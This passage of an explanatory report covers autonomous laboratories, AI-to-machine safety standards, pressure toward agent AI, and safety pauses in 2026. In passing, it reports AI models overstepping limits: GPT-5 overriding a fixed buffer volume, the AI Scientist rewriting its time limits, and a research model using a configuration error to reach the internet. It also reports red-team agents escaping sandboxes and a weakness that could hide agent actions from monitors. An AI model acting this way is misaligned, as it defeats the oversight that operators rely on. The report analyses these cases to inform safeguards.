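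The same approach has also been used for catalysts and enzymes. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a review, describes Flex-Cat, which used Bayesian optimisation to run 680 catalyst experiments in pressurised reactors. A group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison published SAMPLE, which searches for heat-tolerant enzymes, in 2024. Its optimiser combines gene fragments from a fixed set, and a robotic system makes each protein and measures its stability. Four copies of the optimiser searched differently, but all found enzymes with greater heat tolerance.

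None of these optimisers can propose a new kind of experiment. If the best material needs an ingredient missing from the list, the search will never find it.

### A language model that fills part of a well

A laboratory can use a language model and still keep X narrow. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, did this in a project that OpenAI announced in February 2026 in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins in an extract of broken-open bacteria, without living cells. They aimed to make a fluorescent test protein at the lowest cost per gram. The experiments ran in Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston, where machines carry out work that customers order remotely.

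In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 design reactions for 384-well plates. Nine microlitres of each 20-microlitre reaction were fixed: five of cell extract, two of DNA and two of a basic buffer. GPT-5 decided how to fill the other eleven from a list of available reagents. A software schema, a set of rules that a design must satisfy, then checked the layout, the controls, the stock of each reagent and the permitted volumes. Many designs failed, so the team generated twice as many as it needed. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the programs that drove the machines, because the team had decided not to let GPT-5 write them.

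Over six months and 480 plates, the cost fell to $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best published mixture. The yield rose from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre. According to Ginkgo's press release on ManufacturingTomorrow, the company now sells an improved mixture, and the work had not yet been peer reviewed. The result may not carry over to every protein. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new mixtures on twelve others, sensitive tests detected nine, but a standard laboratory analysis showed only six.

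A physical experiment can also mislead the search. The cheapest mixture made 3.04 grams per litre in two-millilitre tubes but only 0.29 in the small wells. Another mixture made the same amount in tubes and 0.72 in the wells. Smith and colleagues think the difference comes from how much oxygen reaches the liquid. Nearly all the scoring took place in the wells, so it measured something related but not identical to the goal. The team therefore retested the leading mixtures in tubes.

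Two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws, and both had passed the schema. In one, GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of buffer to make room for more reagents. The volumes in the design totalled 20 microlitres, but the wells received more. Yunxin Joy Jiao, an OpenAI researcher on the project, said in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that when the team offered new reagents, the model "tried to squeeze in as many as it possibly could". In the other flawed plate, a unit-conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose, and no protein formed.

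Smith and colleagues changed the schema to prevent the buffer error from happening again. Neither plate did any harm, because a wrong mixture of sugars, salts and cell extract in a sealed well is just a failed experiment. An error rate of 0.4% per plate is excellent if the worst outcome is a wasted plate, but it would be far too high if some combinations of the listed reagents were dangerous.

Starting in the fourth of six rounds, the team gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, the schema's code, and the preprint that reported the previous record. Results improved sharply, but the team had also introduced better DNA and cell extract, so the experiment does not show how much the new resources contributed. These resources did not widen X, because GPT-5 still had to submit plates in the same format. It suggested more than twenty new reagents, but people decided which ones to buy and add to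 the list.

### Language models that write the procedure

Coscientist, a Carnegie Mellon University system described in *Nature* in December 2023, gave its model much more freedom. According to *From Generalist to Specialist* (2024), a survey of language models in chemistry, Coscientist used OpenAI's GPT-4 to design, plan and perform experiments, and its developers tested it on six kinds of task. A user typed a goal, and the model searched for information and wrote code for a liquid-dispensing machine. People carried plates between machines but did not make the experimental decisions.

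Nobody can review in advance every procedure that such a system might write. A machine with 20 basic operations would have 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, possible ten-step sequences, even before anyone chose amounts and temperatures. Most would be useless and some dangerous. The checks therefore have to run on each procedure after the model writes it and before the machine starts.

According to the trade publication R&D World, scientists using AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, describe an experiment in ordinary language. A group of agents then calculates the amounts, arranges the vials and writes instructions for a robotic workstation. A language model checks the instructions against a list including units, timing and transfers between plates, and can repeat the check several times before a person reviews the result.

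The developers tried 20 versions of AutoLabs, ten times each, on five experiments of increasing difficulty. The workstation loaded the final version's instructions every time for four experiments and had occasional problems with the fifth. It physically carried out only two of the five in full. Checks without a checklist were better at catching wrong amounts of chemicals, though they sometimes added unnecessary water, while checks with a checklist were better at correcting the procedure.

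An expert engineer working with AutoLabs got much better results than the system did alone, but still missed a cap assigned to the wrong plate and a delay that ruined a timed experiment. When non-experts answered the system's questions, the results were worse than when it worked alone. So a human gate in a laboratory needs someone who understands the equipment as well as the science.

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden used a language model only after they had chosen which hypotheses to test. They started with about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast and used a program to find logical rules in them, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*. Combining 735 sets of rules with measurements of the cells' chemistry gave 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. The researchers chose hypotheses about five of the amino acids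 to test. The language model then designed the experiments and translated them into instructions for the machines.

Some predictions failed. Arginine did not protect yeast from lithium, and glutamate did not protect it from formic acid. The system used the glutamate data to propose a related compound, aminoadipate, which raised growth under formic acid by about 7% for each additional millimole per litre. The team believes nobody had shown this before. The system also keeps its failures in a database. When it later proposed that proline would protect against formic acid, it found old measurements that contradicted the idea and gave the test a lower priority, which saved time and meant one fewer physical experiment.

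AutoDNA, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, covers the widest set of experiments. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how its six language-model agents take a request in ordinary words, read papers, design a procedure, check which reagents are in stock, write the control code, run it on more than 20 instruments and decide whether to try again. To make the instruments usable, an agent reads their manuals and breaks each instrument's operation into simple commands. The commands for a thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, are to set a temperature and to start.

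In a test for particular DNA sequences, the code-writing agent added a command to close the tubes during heating without being told to. It also detected that its code omitted a reagent transfer, an error that would have made two instruments run on empty wells. The measurements agreed with those from a person who did the same test by hand.

The agents were then told to improve a method of building DNA one unit at a time. Wu and colleagues emphasise that no person set the ranges. The agents decided for themselves to compare washing liquids, add a detergent and raise the concentration of an enzyme. Over five rounds of changes the yield per step rose from 93% to about 98%, and a later analysis gave 97.7%. Small gains matter here because the errors multiply. If a share y of the strands grows correctly at each step, the share that is still correct after n steps is

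yⁿ

For n = 100, that is about 0.07% at a yield of 93% and about 10% at 97.7%.

*Nature* published the AutoDNA paper on 4 November 2026. According to 中村 (2026), *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, the system's main demonstration used 11,382 machine operations to store digital data in DNA and read it back without error. People still refilled the reagents and maintained the equipment.

| System | Who set the goal | What cleared a run | What the machines could do |
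|---|---|---|---|
| PoLARIS | Scientists | Ranges fixed in advance | Mix, heat and measure droplets |
| SAMPLE | Researchers | A fixed set of gene fragments | Make proteins and test their stability |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | OpenAI and Ginkgo | A software schema | Fill, incubate and measure plates |
| Coscientist | The user | No human decision in its chemistry test | Dispense, heat and shake small samples |
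| AutoLabs | The user | Self-checks, then a person | Dispense, heat and stir on one workstation |
| Chalmers system | Researchers | Researchers chose the hypotheses and set safety limits | Grow yeast, take samples and analyse them |
| AutoDNA | The user | The system's own agents | Make, copy, read and store DNA |

The danger of using a language model depends partly on what the model can change. GPT-5 at Ginkgo could change only the contents of eleven microlitres, because people had fixed everything else. AutoDNA's agents can change the procedure itself, even shortly before it runs. If a heater is busy, for example, they rewrite the code to use a thermal cycler. That is sensible scheduling, but a person who approved the original procedure has not approved the new one. An approval should therefore apply to the final code, and any later change should cancel it.

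### Limits that the model cannot change

The strongest safeguards work whatever the model writes. A heater with a maximum temperature built into its electronics will not exceed it, and a pump cannot deliver a chemical that is not in the room. Software limits can do the same job if the model cannot edit them. The AI Scientist could rewrite its own time limits, so they were not a reliable safeguard.

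Anthropic is trying to make such limits part of a common standard. Its *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* describes a driver, which is software between an AI agent and a machine. The agent can ask the driver to read a value or change a setting. The driver also gives the agent a file listing what the machine can measure, what can be adjusted and which safety limits apply. A limit might restrict a robot arm's speed and angles, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*. The standard works with any model and any device that a program can control. Business Standard's *Anthropic's new AI tool can conduct scientific experiments* reports that Jonah Cool, who leads science partnerships at Anthropic, told the Financial Times that this is a leap from agents that analyse data to agents that do physical experiments.

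Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon connected a set of incompatible instruments in eight hours, a job that usually took weeks. At QuEra, which builds quantum computers, copies of Claude worked overnight on a program that restores a laser to its correct frequency. The new program took six seconds and succeeded in 99.3% of 700 trials, compared with 150 seconds and a 58% success rate for the old one.

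The Carnegie Mellon team also created six faults on purpose, and the standard blocked all of them before any machine moved. Six tests are limited evidence, because a standard that missed 39% of such faults would still catch all six about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The limits also depend on what the user enters, since laboratories describe their own machines to the driver, sometimes through a conversation with an agent.

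Safety limits do not correct a model's misunderstanding. At the drug company Genentech, Claude treated foam in a protein sample as a software problem and kept repeating the same command until a person explained that the cause was physical. Each command was presumably within the permitted range. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight.

eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* points out that the announcement does not explain how the standard will verify who is sending commands, restrict each agent to certain machines, or record what happened. These are serious gaps for equipment on a network, because an intruder who takes over an agent would inherit its access. A temperature limit would still hold, but it would not stop the intruder from running a harmful procedure at a permitted temperature.

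A list of approved reagents is a useful second limit. At Ginkgo, people supplied the list and the schema enforced it. AutoDNA's reagent agent is instead meant to reject procedures that need something the laboratory does not have. A reagent in stock can still be dangerous in combination with another, so a safe list has to include rules about combinations.

Operators can also test a procedure before using the real materials. AZoM describes a laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory where researchers try out robots and commands with water or other nontoxic chemicals. This catches collisions and missing steps, but not reactions that occur only with the real ingredients. Tests of whether a machine could execute AI-written biological procedures are also becoming more systematic. Jiang et al. (2026) built an evaluation for their system ProtoPilot from 294 laboratory tasks, with checks for each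 device and expert judgements.

According to Asharq Al-Awsat's summary of his August 2026 article in *Science*, Milad Abolhasani, a self-driving laboratory researcher at North Carolina State, argued that designers should specify which experiments the system may do, what conditions must stop it and which decisions need a researcher's approval when they plan the laboratory. He said they should also keep records and make it possible for a person to intervene.

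### DNA orders, remote laboratories and the law

One safeguard in biology lies outside the laboratory, with the companies that make DNA to order. They can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A US federal framework of April 2024 made such screening a condition of buying synthetic DNA with federal research money, and an executive order in May 2025 called for the framework to be revised. British guidance from October 2024 is voluntary.

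Supplier screening covers DNA that a laboratory orders, as the Ginkgo project did for part of its supply, but not DNA that a laboratory builds itself. A system such as AutoDNA therefore needs the same check in its own software, after the agents choose a sequence and before the code reaches the machines. The check has to run outside the agents, because a language model that both writes the code and judges the sequence could make the same mistake twice.

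From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will apply to safety functions that use AI, and some of them will need approval from an independent certification body, according to The Next Web. The regulation excludes machines built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories, so it will probably affect manufacturers of robot arms more than university groups that assemble their own equipment.

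DNA screening and machine certification do not determine who may send an experiment to a cloud laboratory. These laboratories were already useful in early 2020, when some researchers shut out of their own buildings submitted experiments remotely (Mint, *Regulation please*). The operator of a cloud laboratory is well placed to verify customers and refuse procedures, since every order passes through its software. Ginkgo's schema shows that such a check can work at scale, although it was designed to find invalid experiments, not malicious ones. Ginkgo has released the schema as open source, so other laboratories could add their own rules.

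### Does slow and costly hardware limit the harm?

According to Mint's article, AI-run laboratories should be regulated because rogue agents could produce something deadly. The opposing argument is that physical work already limits what these systems can do. A program can score a million packing rules, but every chemical experiment uses up materials and machine time. *ChemWorld* (2026), which proposes simulated laboratories for testing agents, notes that samples, access to instruments and waiting times limit repeated experiments on real materials.

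The Ginkgo project tested 29,527 mixtures in the six rounds, or about 160 a day. At that rate, the million candidates of a FunSearch run would take about 17 years. If every well on all 480 plates held a full reaction, the total volume would be less than four litres. People had to prepare and load the reagents, so the laboratory could not have continued for long without them. Smith and colleagues report that supplies, not staff, account for most of the cost of automated experiments, so removing the remaining people would not make the experiments much cheaper.

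These limits make an accidental discovery less likely, because a smaller N lowers the bound Nq. They do much less against deliberate misuse, because somebody who already knows what to make needs one successful run, not a search. Some harms also need only a small amount of material, and other people can use information from an experiment at a larger scale.

A slow experiment does not guarantee that anyone will notice a mistake. The Ginkgo reactions usually incubated for 20 hours, which left plenty of time to inspect a plate, but the team discovered both flawed designs only after the experiments had finished.

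Some automated laboratories are also getting faster. At Ginkgo, the first three rounds used 242 plates in about four months, and the last three used 238 in two. AutoDNA cut one set of experiments from 1,435 minutes to 399 by combining similar procedures. OpenAI describes slow laboratory work as the constraint that autonomous laboratories are meant to remove. In an AZoM article about their work, Argonne's researchers said their system was not yet faster than a human scientist, though it could work through the night.

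The case for regulation is strongest for laboratories that combine a wide range of possible experiments with remote access and little human handling. A PoLARIS-style machine with a few harmless ingredients needs little more than ordinary laboratory safety rules. A cloud laboratory that accepts any procedure from any customer's agent should have to screen customers, sequences and combinations of reagents, and keep a record of every run.

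## Commercial and scientific pressure toward autonomous discovery

Google published Co-Scientist as a system that proposes hypotheses for scientists to test, and within months had connected it to a semi-automated reactor. Designers often have reasons to loosen a system's restrictions later. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016).

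### Branwen's two claims

Branwen was responding to the idea that Karnofsky had defended, an AI that calculates and leaves every action to people. His first claim is economic and relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one part of a process takes a share p of the total time and becomes k times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times faster. However large k gets, the result never exceeds 1/(1 − p). Branwen's example is a trading program whose human supervisor accounts for half of the delay in each decision. Better software can never make that program more than twice as fast, so a rival without a supervisor has a large advantage. As the software improves, the supervisor accounts for more of the remaining delay, and the gain from removing the supervisor grows.

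People can also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where each player has a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By Branwen's account, from around 2007 games were increasingly decided by the human players' mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

His second claim is that agents will also be better at learning and reasoning, because a system that can choose which data to collect and how long to work on each question learns more from the same resources. He adds a short proof that the best agent cannot be worse than the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and so behave like a tool. He accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing at once may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to remain.

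An older forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. If someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the resources they control, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. This could happen with a system that writes open-ended plans, such as Co-Scientist. It could hardly happen with a generator that writes packing functions, because a function would not score higher for recommending that the generator be allowed to act.

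### Where people slow discovery down

Software development has largely gone the way Branwen expected. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff once copied short pieces of code from chatbots into text editors. Agents later began to edit whole files on their own. Copying had given people a weak check on the code, but it disappeared because it was slow. Human code review now limits Anthropic's output, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and the company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. The company that He and colleagues studied faced the same bottleneck, and a growing share of its changes went through without human review.

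Generate-and-verify is different because its search has run without people from the start. Nobody approved FunSearch's million candidates one by one, so giving the generator tools would not remove any human delay from the search. The delay comes before and after the search, when people write the evaluator and decide whether to use the winning candidate.

If experts spend twelve weeks designing an evaluator and the search takes three, an instant search would make the project 1.25 times faster (15/12), while halving the design time would make it 1.67 times faster (15/9). The economic pressure is therefore mainly to speed up evaluator design and the adoption decision. If a company let an agent write the evaluator, people would no longer have chosen and checked the test used in the search, even if the generator stayed as restricted as before.

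By the same arithmetic, human approval adds relatively little time in slow laboratories. Ginkgo's protein reactions usually incubated for 20 hours. If a scientist needs an hour to read each design, removing that hour shortens the cycle from 21 hours to 20, making it only 1.05 times faster. In Branwen's trading example, by contrast, a person cannot approve a trade within microseconds. The competitive pressure to remove people therefore depends on how long the rest of the process takes, which varies enormously between fields.

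### Whether acting improves learning

The mathematics behind Branwen's second claim is sound. Suppose chemists want to find the lowest temperature at which a reaction works, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, to within a tenth of a degree. Testing every tenth of a degree takes about 1,000 experiments. If they instead test the midpoint, then the midpoint of whichever half must contain the answer, and so on, they need only ten, because ten halvings shrink the range by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In general, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε experiments if all of them are chosen in advance, but only on the order of log(1/ε) if each is chosen using the result of the last.

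But a few lines of code can choose the next midpoint. FunSearch also adapts to its results, since its database uses the functions' scores to pick which ones go into each prompt. In both cases a fixed program makes the choice, and the model gains no ability that it could use elsewhere. Many of the actions Branwen describes also affect nothing outside the computer, such as a neural network choosing which part of an image to study or which examples to train on.

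One of his commercial examples is YouTube, which replaced a model that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for the results of its choices. The lead researcher called it YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. The new model could still only recommend videos. It did better because its training accounted for where its recommendations would lead viewers. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle to remove this kind of incentive. As the YouTube case shows, a system's objective can become more like an agent's without the system being able to do anything new.

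Language models also complicate the claim, because they got most of their knowledge by predicting text people had already written, without taking any actions. Developers added reinforcement learning and tools later.

Discovery systems support a narrower version of Branwen's claim. The experiment tool that improved Peng and colleagues' packing rules needed only a processor and some practice data, so an operator can allow it in a sandbox with no network access. The proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool also assumes an agent that has learned when not to act. In Lv and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o did worse as an agent than in a fixed workflow, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested abandoned promising ideas after small experiments. Operators have to choose among existing agents, and an imperfect agent can do harm with the freedom that the proof relies on.

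### Problems without an automatic evaluator

Scientific pressure is harder to resist because many questions cannot be settled on a computer. Novikov and colleagues put tasks that need manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope. Google has kept this limit for its customers. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) offers the system for problems "that you can define in code and objectively measure".

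In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic observes that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where checking is fairly quick. In mathematics, for example, AI agents are solving several of Paul Erdős's long-open problems each month. In the life sciences, checking a result is more complicated and expensive, and AI has only begun to speed up the work.

Researchers can replace an experiment with a simulation, which keeps the system score-only but adds measurement error. A simple model gives a sense of the cost. Suppose the true quality of the candidates and their simulated scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of ρ between them. If a search picks the best of N candidates by simulated score, the winner's true quality is on average

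ρ · m(N)

standard deviations above the mean, where m(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws from a bell curve. For five draws m is about 1.16, and for 10,000 it is about 3.85. With a poor simulation, where ρ = 0.3, the best of 10,000 simulated candidates is therefore about 1.16 standard deviations above average. A laboratory would do as well by picking five candidates at random and measuring them accurately.

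With ρ = 0.9, the simulated search reaches about 3.5, which a small laboratory could not match. Google's job-scheduling rule was probably close to this case, because its simulator replayed real workloads and the gain persisted in the data centres. Scientists who study cells or new materials are often much nearer the first case, so they have a strong reason to want real experiments.

That reason does not justify letting the model run the experiments. A group can simulate 10,000 candidates and have people test the best five, much as the Virtual Lab's researchers did with their nanobodies. The model needs direct access to the machines only when the experiments are so fast or numerous that people cannot pass the results along.

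A program can score well without answering the scientific question. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), Google's announcement of the commercial version, reports that a laboratory at Old Dominion University used AlphaEvolve to search for programs that model how death rates change with age. After about 500 evaluations, AlphaEvolve had rediscovered the Kannisto model, which researchers published in the 1990s. The laboratory's leader says it did so without any prior knowledge of that literature, which is doubtful because the Gemini models were probably trained on text about the Kannisto model. A formula that fits the death rates also does not explain why organisms age. The laboratory plans to connect its programs to biological mechanisms that researchers can test, which will require experiments.

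### Selling a score-only system

Google released AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026, after a private preview that began in December 2025. The search works as Novikov and colleagues described it, but Google Cloud runs the generator and the database, while the customer writes the evaluator. The customer's computer requests candidates, runs them and sends back the scores.

The customer can therefore keep the evaluator and the data on its own machines. It must also sandbox the candidate programs, because they run wherever it puts the evaluator. AlphaEvolve's safety as a product now depends on thousands of separate sandboxing decisions, most of them made by people who bought it to speed up their software.

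Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius list many customers, and in each case below a computer could score the result.

| Customer | What the search tried to improve | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| FM Logistic, a warehouse operator | Routes through a warehouse | 10.4% better |
| Klarna, a payments company | Speed and quality of model training | Speed doubled, with better quality |
| PacBio, a maker of DNA-sequencing instruments | Accuracy of a model that corrects reading errors | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants |
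| Coolblue, a retailer | Sales forecasts for the next 28 days | Error cut by over 5% |

A single evaluation score can involve a lot of judgement, as Coolblue's does. A standard measure of forecast error adds up the absolute errors and divides by total sales. If a shop sells 100 units, forecasts of 90 and 110 both have an error of 10%, so a search using only this measure would rank them equally. But a forecast of 90 may leave the shelves empty, so Coolblue added a strict penalty for forecasting too little. It also scored the first seven days along with the full 28, because a forecast that is good over a month can still be poor for the coming week.

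BASF, the chemical company, used AlphaEvolve to model its supply network, including the decisions its staff make every day. The evaluator presumably compared the models with past decisions. This comparison can score work that depends on human judgement, but it rewards agreement with the staff even where they were wrong.

The customer accounts are weak evidence of how well AlphaEvolve works. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) notes that every figure comes from Google or a customer, that none has been independently tested, and that the announcement gives no price. Companies for which AlphaEvolve failed also have little reason to appear in the announcement. The customer list does show that large companies will put work into a system that cannot act for them, provided they have a metric to improve.

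### Companies that want a researcher

AI companies are aiming for much more autonomy. OpenAI has a target of an automated researcher by March 2028, and it has published figures on how its staff use agents now. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. Over 230 working days, that would be about $138,000 a year, comparable to a salary. Research planning still made up very little of what the agents wrote.

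Anthropic measures how much of its AI research falls at each level of a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research group. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the scale runs from 0, for work without AI, to 5, for work that AI does with no person involved. At level 4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work had reached level 5.

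These figures come from the company's own records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The jump from almost nothing to a quarter is probably too large to come from the measurement method alone, but the exact share deserves little confidence.

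METR examined Anthropic's progress from the inside and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. According to the report, METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative because it could help other developers. A summary by the website Globaia puts the pace of progress at about double and refers to improvement on well-specified tasks. If that is accurate, the acceleration is greatest where success can be clearly defined, which is also where generate-and-verify works.

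Anthropic's monitoring data show that automated systems do most of the checking at this scale. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its busiest internal platform in August, and an automatic monitor checked each action before it took effect. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in all. If people had spent ten seconds on each decision, the checking would have taken 2.8 million hours, or a month's work for more than 18,000 people. Another system looks for problems afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

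Like the evaluator in a score-only system, the monitor checks what the model produces before it can affect the world. But the monitor allows an action unless it detects a problem, while a packing evaluator gives a candidate no influence beyond its test run unless the candidate scores well. A new kind of harmful action could therefore pass the monitor because nobody had anticipated it, whereas a strange candidate usually gets a low score.

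Investors are also paying for autonomy. FutureHouse, which built Robin, spun off Edison Scientific in 2025 to sell its research agents. Periodic Labs, which plans to join AI to automated laboratories, announced $300 million in funding the same year. These investments reflect expectations of value and are not evidence that the systems already work. Public programmes have supported narrower systems. Under a partnership with the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, Oak Ridge National Laboratory connected AlphaEvolve to Frontier, its largest supercomputer. Frontier compiles each candidate program for its own processors, runs it, and checks it against rules for numerical accuracy. No person is involved in this loop, and the model gains no new ways to act.

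### What the pauses of 2026 restricted

The break-in at Hugging Face in July led to the first large steps in the other direction. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, and later restored it with tighter restrictions, which remained in place. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, but this only delayed their training.

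On 7 August OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, its strongest model, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it required staff to run the model only in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that other models had been using almost three times as much computing power as Astra-class work, so total research computing fell by only a little over 2%.

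A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI also stopped using its most advanced models internally. During the pause, the company set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired those flaws and restarted training on 1 October.

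OpenAI resumed training after the delay but kept internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This took away the models' ability to use the internet instead of telling them not to use it. The ban works only if it is enforced, however. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

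Anthropic also paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks in the summer and used the time to work on its safeguards.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for government regulation and a wider slowdown. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted laboratories to rely on independent evaluators, and President Trump rejected new rules and dismissed the fears as a hoax. The essay did not delay or restrict anything. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment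 teams. Evaluators with such access can discover a dangerous practice, but someone else has to stop it. METR's redacted report also shows that the public may learn much less than the evaluators do.

At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It did not delay any training or remove any model's tools or permissions.

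OpenAI's internet ban was therefore the clearest restriction on what models could do, but the company imposed it on itself after an incident and can lift it. None of these measures required discovery systems to be score-only, and after the ban a model in training could still act within its environment.

### Why some users may keep the restricted design

The cost of running agents gives developers only a weak reason to stay with score-only designs. Peng and colleagues' agents cost only a few dollars a run, and Ishibashi and colleagues' agents outperformed single calls using the same number of tokens. Supervising an agent costs its operator more. A packing search needs a good sandbox and a few hours of an engineer's time at the end, while an agent with accounts, files and a network needs continuous monitoring.

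Auditability is a stronger reason. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius ask customers for a deterministic evaluator, which gives the same score whenever it runs the same program. Anyone with the stored candidates can therefore check every step of a search without reproducing the model's choices. Klarna's search produced nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks, and InfoQ reports that financial regulation required the company to maintain bit-exact reproducibility, meaning results identical to the last digit. An auditor could rerun all the programs or just the winning one. To audit an agent, the auditor would have to reconstruct what each website and machine had returned at the time.

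Liability could matter even more, depending on who pays when something goes wrong. Suppose that an agent would bring an operator extra value ΔV and cost an extra ΔC to run, that it causes a serious accident with probability p, and that the accident does damage L. If the operator has to pay a share s of the damage, the agent is worth using when

ΔV > ΔC + s · p · L

Suppose ΔV is $50,000, ΔC is $10,000, p is one in a thousand and L is $100 million. The expected damage, pL, is $100,000. An operator who must pay all of it would choose the score-only system, because $10,000 + $100,000 is more than $50,000. An operator who pays a fifth of it would choose the agent, because the total is then $30,000. The choice changes when the operator's share, s, is 0.4. These numbers are invented, and a real operator would not know p, but the formula shows why competition can favour agents even when they do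 more harm than good overall. Operators take damage to outsiders into account only as far as the law or the market makes them pay for it.

The incidents at OpenAI suggest that such damage often affects others. According to The Straits Times, the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A score-only system with a sound sandbox does not cause such incidents, and its operator can show which program went into use and who approved it.

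The most common reason not to move to an agent may be that the existing system performs well enough. FM Logistic's routes were already highly optimised, and a 10.4% improvement saved its staff more than 15,000 kilometres of travel. An agent might find another percent or two, but a warehouse operator has little reason to take on more risk for that gain. An AI company racing a rival, or a mathematician chasing a record, might value the same gain very highly.

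Google's AlphaEvolve Skill, an add-on for coding tools such as Claude Code, shows how the two designs may combine by letting a coding agent set up and run an AlphaEvolve search. The generator in that search still has no tools, and its candidates still go to an evaluator. But the agent may be helping to define the problem, write the evaluator and install the winner, the steps where Amdahl's law puts the most pressure on people. Dmitrii Batkovich, director of engineering at the software company JetBrains, says that its engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision". An operator who wants the same arrangement with an agent can let it start searches but deny it write access to the evaluator and the live system.

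## Scientist AI: a proposal to build the model without agency

Denying an agent write access limits what it can do but leaves the underlying model unchanged. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, wants to change the model itself. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he, Cohen and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, which would explain data and estimate probabilities without having goals of its own. Despite the similar name, it is almost the opposite of Sakana's AI Scientist, which runs its own experiments.

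Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports LawZero's funding as $30 million, about a tenth of what Periodic Labs announced that year for automated laboratories. The Canadian article *How to keep AI in check?*, from Be Giant, gives $40 million, which is probably the same sum in Canadian dollars.

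### Theories and probabilities

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories, which are cause-and-effect explanations of the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. The weight of a theory T, given data D, follows Bayes' rule:

P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−length of T in bits) · P(D | T)

The first factor favours short theories and the second favours theories that make the data likely. A theory matches a rival that is ten bits shorter only if it makes the data 1,024 times as likely as the rival does.

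To find the probability of an answer Y to a question X, the inference machine averages over the theories:

P(Y | X) = Σ_T P(T | D) · P(Y | X, T)

Suppose two theories explain a new compound equally well. One gives a 0.9 probability that heating it will cause an explosion, and the other gives 0.01. The average is 0.455, so a careful chemist would not heat it. A system that settled on one theory might report 0.01 with complete confidence.

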